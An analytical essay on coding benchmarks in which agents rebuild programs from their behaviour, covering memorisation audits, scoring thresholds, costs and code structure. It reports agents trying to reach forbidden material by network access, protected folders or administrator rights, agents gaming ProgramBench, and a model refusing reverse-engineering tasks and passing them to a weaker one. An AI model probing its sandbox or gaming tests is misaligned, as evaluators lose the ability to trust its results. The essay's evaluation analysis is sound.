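Evaluators can also look for copied text in what the agent submits. *E2E-SWE* (2026), which has agents build whole codebases from a specification, divides the code into tokens (names, numbers and symbols) and collects every run of 12 consecutive tokens. If G is the collection from the agent's code and R the one from the original, the overlap is

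|G ∩ R| / |G|,

the share of the agent's runs that also occur in the original. Overlap was strongest for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, but even substantial overlap was far from a guarantee that the agent had solved the task.

A measure like this detects recitation but is easy to defeat, even by accident. If a model remembers a file perfectly but replaces every twelfth token with something new, it changes about 8% of the tokens, and the overlap can fall to zero because every run of 12 tokens includes a replaced one.

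For ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues compared the structure of the candidates' code with that of the originals. They included only the 207 candidates that passed at least 75% of the tests, so that the programs they compared behaved similarly. The median candidate had 1,173 lines in three files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the median original. For the four models they examined more closely, the median candidate had 10 to 29% as many functions as the original. These programs are clearly not copies of the original codebases, but they could still contain remembered passages or a condensed version of the original's main algorithm.

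### RecreationWorld's two audits

*RecreationWorld* (Bai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extends the reference-program task to applications with windows, menus and buttons. The benchmark, from Alibaba, has 250 tasks, 50 each on Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web. An agent clicks and types in the running application, reads the screen, and has up to 20 hours to write its own version. Hidden tests then check how the new application behaves and looks. On all platforms except the web, the agent isn't supposed to see the original's code.

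Bai and colleagues checked the submissions of four models for copied lines. They removed comments, common syntax and standard interface code from both programs, matched the remaining identical lines one to one, and divided the number of matches by the length of the original:

| Platform | Highest overlap | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | 3.19% | 0.06% |
| Android | 1.87% | 0.04% |
| Ubuntu | 1.73% | 0.01% |
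| Windows | 1.38% | 0.09% |

In the submissions with the highest overlap, the matching code consisted of short calls to system functions, declarations and isolated pieces of logic. The researchers conclude that verbatim recall of large amounts of code is unlikely to explain the scores, but acknowledge that their method can't detect memorized code with new names or a different structure.

The percentages look smaller partly because Bai and colleagues divide by the length of the original. The median submission was only 16.9% as long as its original, so its overlap could not exceed 16.9% even if every line were copied. Dividing by the length of the submission, as E2E-SWE does, would multiply the figures by about six for a submission of median relative length. The median on Windows would then still be only about 0.5%, but the highest value on macOS would be about 19%. The audit is therefore good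 evidence that typical submissions contain little copied text, but weaker evidence about the most extreme ones.

Many agents also switched interface toolkits. When the original used Electron, Tauri or Wails, which build desktop applications from web code, 75% of the submissions on Ubuntu and macOS used the system's own toolkit instead. After such a switch, few lines of code could match the original even if the agent remembered the whole design.

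Bai and colleagues left the web tasks out of this audit. A browser has to download a page's code to display it, so the agent can read that code during the task. A matching line therefore wouldn't show that the model had remembered it. The references are also finished builds, which aren't comparable with the source files an agent writes. In these tasks, the evaluators protect only the tests and the recorded correct results. If they detect that a submission directly repackages the original page, they cap its score at 10%.

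A second audit counted commands that looked like attempts to reach forbidden material by connecting to the outside network, opening protected folders, taking apart the installed original, or gaining administrator rights. Of the models compared, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had the highest average in all four categories. Its rate of network attempts was 1.57 times that of GPT-6 Astra, which ranked second, and its rate for protected folders was nearly twice the next highest. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate for protected folders. The counts include failed and blocked attempts, so they don't show whether agents obtained any forbidden material.

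This second audit helps rule out copying during the task, but it provides no evidence about memory, because an agent that remembers the code doesn't need to open any folder.

### Why low overlap proves little

People also cite low overlap in disputes about software licenses. In March 2026, the maintainer of the Python library chardet released a version written with an AI agent under a more permissive license. When the original author objected, the maintainer replied that the code-comparison tool JPlag had found at most 1.29% similarity with the previous version.

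In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) tested whether a low similarity score is evidence that code was written independently. They gave three coding agents the full source of six Python projects and asked for three ground-up redesigns per agent and project. Of the 54 rewrites, 42 had a JPlag similarity below 25%, and 34 of those also passed a fixed set of behavioral tests. Six scored below 5%, while unrelated rewrites in the study scored up to 10.5% when compared with each other. An agent can therefore have access to the source and still produce code that looks unrelated to it.

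The score also varied from run to run. In 7 of the 18 combinations of agent and project, the scores from three runs with the same instructions fell on both sides of the 25% threshold. These agents were told to restructure the code, unlike an agent working from memory. But ProgramBench's prompt asks for a "new, original codebase", and a model might follow that instruction by rearranging what it remembers.

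Shared features can also wrongly suggest copying. The rewrites kept 54% of the original's external libraries, 44 percentage points more than unrelated projects shared with it, but independent programs for the same task often shared as many. Neither the libraries nor a broader set of names, constants and settings distinguished rewrites from independent programs better than chance. In a reference-program task, the tests themselves require some overlap. Two versions of cal, for example, must contain the same month names and error messages to pass.

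An agent's transcript can show that it remembers the original code even when its finished code looks different. *ReproBAIT* (2026) has agents build biological AI tools from a paper or just its abstract. A model judge read 72 transcripts for details that the agent could not have taken from the supplied material. It found clear evidence of recall in 7 runs and suggestive evidence in another 17. For one tool, RFD3, the judge flagged 4 of 24 runs, although no measured attempt shared more than 0.3% of its code with the original. Some flags may be mistakes, since the judge flagged more runs when the agent had the full paper, where it could have found the details. The judge may also miss some recall, because a model can use what it remembers without mentioning it.

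### Programs that no model has seen

Newly written programs would avoid these problems, because no model could have seen their code. Epoch AI expects the abilities that MirrorCode measures to carry over to unseen codebases. To test that, an evaluator could compare agents' scores on new programs with their scores on public ones of similar size, type and difficulty. The gap would be an estimate of how much remembering the particular program contributes to the scores on public ones.

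MirrorCode's three private targets aren't enough for this test. Epoch AI has not released these tasks, which makes it harder for developers to train on the tests. But it describes MirrorCode's tasks in general as rebuilding open-source programs, so the original code for the private targets may still be in the training data. Even if all three programs were new, the sample would be too small. An agent that solved two of three could have a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99%, at 95% confidence.

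To measure a gap to within 20 points at that confidence level, an evaluator would need about 48 new programs and 48 public ones if agents solve about half of them. Fewer would be enough if the evaluator could match them in pairs or use the share of tests passed. Matching also helps keep differences in difficulty from being mistaken for effects of memory. In CrackMeBench, described earlier, GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the new programs but fewer than half of the public ones, probably because the new programs were easier.

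RecreationWorld already includes new material, since its designers wrote 44 of its 50 websites themselves. But the agent can read the original's code in the website tasks, so they don't measure how well it rebuilds an unfamiliar program from behavior alone. Later models may also train on the published sites.

Changing an existing program takes less work. An evaluator who has the source of cal could move the eleven missing days from September 1752 to another month, reword a few rare error messages and compile the result. The task would still be fair, because the agent could discover every change by running the program. If its candidate still left the days out of September 1752 or printed one of the old messages, that behavior would have come from memory, because the program in the sandbox does neither. An old message with unusual wording would be better evidence that the agent remembers the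 source code, because a model can know about the missing days without having seen the code.

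## How well do agents do, and what do the scores measure?

When ProgramBench appeared on 6 May 2026, no model had fully solved any of its 200 tasks. Yang and colleagues gave nine models one run at each task, using the same simple scaffold and each vendor's default settings. A task counts as resolved if the candidate program passes every hidden test, and as almost resolved if it passes at least 95% of them.

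| Model | Resolved | Almost resolved | Calls per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 124 | $0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 94 | $1.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 89 | $0.33 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0% | 0% | 16 | $0.33 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0% | 0% | 18 | $0.04 |
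| GPT 5 mini | 0% | 0% | 15 | $0.03 |

The order at the top depends on very few programs, since 3.0% of 200 is six and 2.5% is five. The share of tests passed separates the models better, but Yang and colleagues warn that it is useful only for comparing models, because one failed test can indicate a fundamental flaw. Largely the same programs were hard for all the models, which did better on small utilities such as the file manager nnn than on FFmpeg, the PHP interpreter or the typesetting program Typst.

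### ProgramBench after May

*The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026) reports that, within a week, OpenAI's new model had solved a task at two levels of reasoning effort, writing one version in C and the other in Python. The program was cmatrix, which fills the terminal with falling characters and is one of the easiest in the set. ProgramBench's leaderboard of 11 May, from Yang and colleagues, shows that GPT-5.5 at the "xhigh" level resolved 0.5% of tasks (this one program) and almost resolved 13.5% (27 programs).

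GPT-5.5 ran on the same number of tasks and with the same scaffold as in the paper, but at a higher effort level. Models reason for longer before acting at higher effort, so some of the increase from GPT 5.4's zero may be due to the setting. Lieret's comparison with Anthropic's best entry, Opus 4.7, is fairer because both models ran at xhigh. GPT-5.5 was well ahead on every metric.

Fully solved tasks were still rare in September. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a results page from the model evaluation company Vals AI, lists a score of 7.0% on what appears to be ProgramBench, third among 66 models. This score is presumably the share of tasks fully solved, since GPT-5.5 had already scored 13.5% on the looser measure in May. The stated margin of 1.81 points also matches the standard error expected from 14 successes in 200 tasks. Vals AI ran the model at maximum effort, so this figure isn't directly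 comparable with the paper's either.

In an interview that Snorkel AI published in June, John Yang guessed that it would be a year to a year and a half before a model could solve 80% of the tasks. He expected the other 20%, which includes SQLite and FFmpeg, to take longer.

Some scores may not belong to the model whose name they carry. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 refused some test prompts and passed others to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The article's chart gives a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, so a score for Fable 5 there may mostly measure Opus 4.8. (The benchmark's prompt calls the task reverse engineering, which could be what set off the safeguards.)

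High scores may also reflect cheating. In July, Snorkel AI (2026) noted that ProgramBench's designers had written about agents gaming the benchmark even with the internet blocked. Anyone comparing scores from May and September would want to know whether someone had read the transcripts of both sets of runs for signs of cheating.

### All the tests, or nearly all

The gap between the two measures is so wide because a program with a few small faults almost never passes every test. The median task has 770 hidden tests. Suppose a candidate fails each one independently with a probability of 1%. It will fail about eight tests, far fewer than the 38 that the looser measure allows, so it is almost certain to count as almost resolved. But its chance of passing all 770 is

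0.99⁷⁷⁰ ≈ 0.0004,

or about one in 2,300. To have an even chance of a perfect score, it would have to fail fewer than one test in 1,100.

MirrorCode's results also depend on the threshold, though less dramatically. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 466*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the benchmark's developers on how many of its 25 programs had at least one successful run:

| Result | Every test passed | Looser threshold |
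|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench, Claude Opus 4.7, 6 May | 0% | 3.0% (at least 95% of tests) |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.5 xhigh, 11 May | 0.5% | 13.5% (at least 95% of tests) |
| MirrorCode, best run by any model, June | 17 of 25 | 21 of 25 (over 99% of tests) |

Neither threshold is ideal for someone who wants to use the copy. A program misses the strict one if it fails on a single obscure option. On the largest ProgramBench task, a program with 732 failures would still meet the looser one, and the score doesn't show whether those failures are scattered or come from one missing feature.

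### Why the same model scored 0% and 56%

MirrorCode's results came out in June 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a solve rate of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* adds 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It also reports the developers' view that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and solved only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The 17 programs with a perfect run make up 68% of the set. This is higher than any single model's solve rate because a program counts if any model solves it once.

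The two secondhand accounts differ on the largest programs. The Decoder reports that no model solved them, but Clark quotes the developers as saying that models successfully rebuilt large programs, including pkl, Apple's configuration language, which has 61,000 lines of code. Both accounts may be accurate. The Decoder was reading a chart of solve rates, while the developers count gotree, their bioinformatics example, as a success even though the best copies failed one test. If the successes on the largest programs also fell just short of passing every test, the chart would show them as failures.

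Opus 4.7 had solved none of ProgramBench's 200 tasks a few weeks earlier. The median original program in ProgramBench has 8,635 lines, about half as many as gotree, so program size can't explain the lower score. MirrorCode's grading isn't more lenient either, since every output has to match exactly.

The agent's working conditions are a more likely explanation. In MirrorCode, the agent can see from the visible tests that it isn't finished, whereas in ProgramBench it has to decide for itself when to stop. MirrorCode also uses programs its developers considered fair, while ProgramBench takes almost any repository that yields an executable. When ProgramBench appeared, critics suspected that it either failed to bring out the models' full ability or set impossible tasks. An evaluator could check which by giving agents a third of ProgramBench's tests and a bigger budget. If scores rose sharply,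 the tasks were possible and the agents had lacked feedback or persistence.

### Working through gotree

Gotree is a toolkit for handling evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the same task would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI.

At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours of work, so the agent was between 6 and 49 times as fast. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, the engineer would cost $8,000 to $68,000, and the agent's $251 would be 0.4 to 3% of that. The $251 covers only the model, not the work of setting up the sandbox or collecting the tests.

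These ratios are only as accurate as the human figure, which is Epoch AI's estimate rather than a measured time. The estimate ranges from two to 17 weeks, a more than eightfold difference. As a rough check, an engineer who wrote the original's 16,000 lines in two weeks would produce 1,600 per working day, which is very fast without AI. Over 17 weeks, the rate would be about 190. The two-week estimate is more believable if the new version can be much shorter than the original, as successful candidates in ProgramBench usually are.

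The estimate also depends on what the engineer already knows and is asked to achieve. A bioinformatician would recognize file formats that a newcomer would have to learn. The engineer might well deliver a useful copy that failed more than one of the 2,001 tests, so a comparison with the agent would have to allow extra weeks for finding the last mistakes. The agent may have seen gotree's source code in training.

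Epoch AI estimates that the hardest programs in MirrorCode would take weeks to months of human work. ProgramBench has no human baseline. In Snorkel AI's interview, Yang says he couldn't write FFmpeg from scratch in a month, but a model perhaps could. Timing engineers on tasks this large would be extremely expensive, so estimates may be the only figures available.

### What a larger budget buys

Epoch AI says many coding benchmarks limit model spending to between $1 and $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. Epoch AI's gotree run cost 66 times as much as Opus 4.7's average run on ProgramBench. An attempt at another of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days with no human involvement. Epoch AI mentions this attempt to show how large the budgets are, not as an example of success.

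The 19-day run cost about $5.70 an hour and the gotree run about $18 an hour, so a run's length is a poor guide to how much computing it used. Cost also varies between models. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same MirrorCode tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as the older Opus 4.1.

ProgramBench's runs were cheap mainly because the agents stopped early. Nearly all of them submitted a program before reaching their limits, so Yang and colleagues rightly conclude that the limits did not hold the models back, though more work might still have improved the programs. GPT 5.4 submitted after an average of 16 calls and 33 cents' worth of computing. An agent that stops this soon won't benefit from a higher limit unless something makes it continue, such as a failing visible test or an instruction to keep checking its work.

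Spending more didn't make up for a weaker model either. Sonnet 4.6 cost seven times as much per task as Opus 4.7 but came close to matching only about half as many programs. To measure how spending affects scores, an evaluator would have to run one model on the same tasks with several budgets.

A change of budget is one reason why Epoch AI's current MirrorCode leaderboard isn't comparable with the June results:

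| | June paper | Current leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | The 15 medium and large ones |
| Languages for the new version | All six for small and medium programs | Two, usually Go and Ada |
| Token limit per attempt | 1 billion, except on large programs | 10 billion |
| Time limit per attempt | None | 7 days |

Each of the leaderboard's 30 tasks gets three attempts, and a model's score is its average rate of perfect solutions across the 15 programs.

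These changes affect scores in different directions. A limit of 10 billion tokens lets an agent do more work on medium-sized programs, but the time limit would have ended the 19-day run just over a third of the way through. Leaving out the small programs affects scores most, because every tested model solved those reliably. A model that solved all ten small programs and four of the others would score 14 out of 25 (56%) on the full set, but only 4 out of 15 (27%) on the leaderboard. A newer model with 50% on the leaderboard might therefore be far better than one with 56% in the paper.

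### The code behind the scores

Neither benchmark grades the quality of the code, but Yang and colleagues compared it with the originals' for the 207 ProgramBench candidates that passed at least three-quarters of the tests. Most of these candidates put everything in one to three files. Two-thirds of them had a flatter folder structure than the original, and only 2% had a deeper one. They also had fewer functions, and the functions were longer:

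| Model | Functions, candidate / original | Average length in lines, candidate / original |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39 / 133 | 29 / 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 / 182 | 35 / 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 / 63 | 42 / 26 |
| GPT 5.4 | 9 / 88 | 26 / 24 |

The originals differ from row to row because each model came close on different programs. Yang and colleagues say the models compensate for having fewer functions by making them longer, but the extra length makes up little of the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro's functions are 1.6 times as long as the originals', but it writes only a sixth as many, so it produces about a quarter as much code.

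Code can be shorter than the original without being worse. The original may support old operating systems and unusual configurations that the tests don't cover, and Python, the language the models used most, needs fewer lines than C. But a candidate that fails up to a quarter of the tests may be short because parts are missing. The sample also covers only 88 of the 200 tasks, and these tend to be the easier ones.

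The models also built their programs differently. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a median of 44% of its final code in its largest single edit and made about 18 changes to existing files per task. Opus 4.7 wrote 67% in its largest edit and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 53%. GPT 5.4 wrote almost everything at once. A program written all at once is likely to end up in one file, and the hidden tests give the agent no reason to split it up afterwards.

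One long file is harder to fix or extend later than a set of small modules. Yang raised this in Snorkel AI's interview, saying that if a model reached 80% by writing single Python files, that would be meaningful, "but we can ask more out of the models". An evaluator could test this by asking a second agent, or a person, to add a feature to each finished program and measuring how long it takes.

### Is copying a program like ordinary software work?

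A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter objected that MirrorCode makes the models look more capable than they are. The reader argued that its programs are mostly collections of standard functions, with little architecture connecting them and countless examples of each function in the training data. The agent can divide the job into small pieces and run the original program to find out exactly what each piece should do. Even then, the reader pointed out, the best model solved only 56% of the tasks, and mostly the simplest.

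Gotree fits this description fairly well, with 16,000 lines spread over 40 commands, or about 400 lines per command. Pkl doesn't fit, because it is a programming language, and the parts that read, check and evaluate code have to work together. Models did worst on ruff, which checks and formats Python code. Many of its checks are largely independent of one another, so a program that divides neatly into small parts can still be very hard to copy.

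Epoch AI says that an agent on the benchmark has to devise a structure for the entire program, because without the source code it can't just translate the program piece by piece. Yang and colleagues defend ProgramBench as realistic by comparing running the original program to asking a product manager what the output should be when a user sets a certain option. They say developers do something similar when they have to learn how a poorly documented system behaves by trying it.

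Running a reference program is like questioning a product manager in that the agent has to choose what to ask. But a product manager can explain what a feature is for, and may also be vague, make mistakes or change their mind. Much of ordinary software work is deciding what the program should do, which a reference program already defines. Programmers also spend much of their time on code that other people wrote and will keep changing, whereas in these benchmarks the work ends when the agent submits.

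In other respects the tasks are harder than ordinary work, because the agent has no internet access and few ready-made libraries. When readers objected that human programmers use the internet, Yang replied that he would like agents to consult language specifications and related code, but not if that raised doubts about whether an improvement was real. So an agent might do better at a company's everyday work than its score suggests, because it could look things up, or it might do worse, because nobody could tell it exactly what to build. The scores are most informative about jobs that resemble the test, such as replacing an old program whose behavior other systems depend on.

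Clark describes the reference program in MirrorCode as an alien object that the agent learns to reproduce purely from its inputs and outputs, and he suggests that very capable agents might one day rebuild human industry in a similar way. But the agents in MirrorCode also had a manual and hundreds of worked examples, and they had probably read much of the original code in training. An unfamiliar machine or institution would come with none of these, and experimenting on it would be slower and more expensive than rerunning a program.
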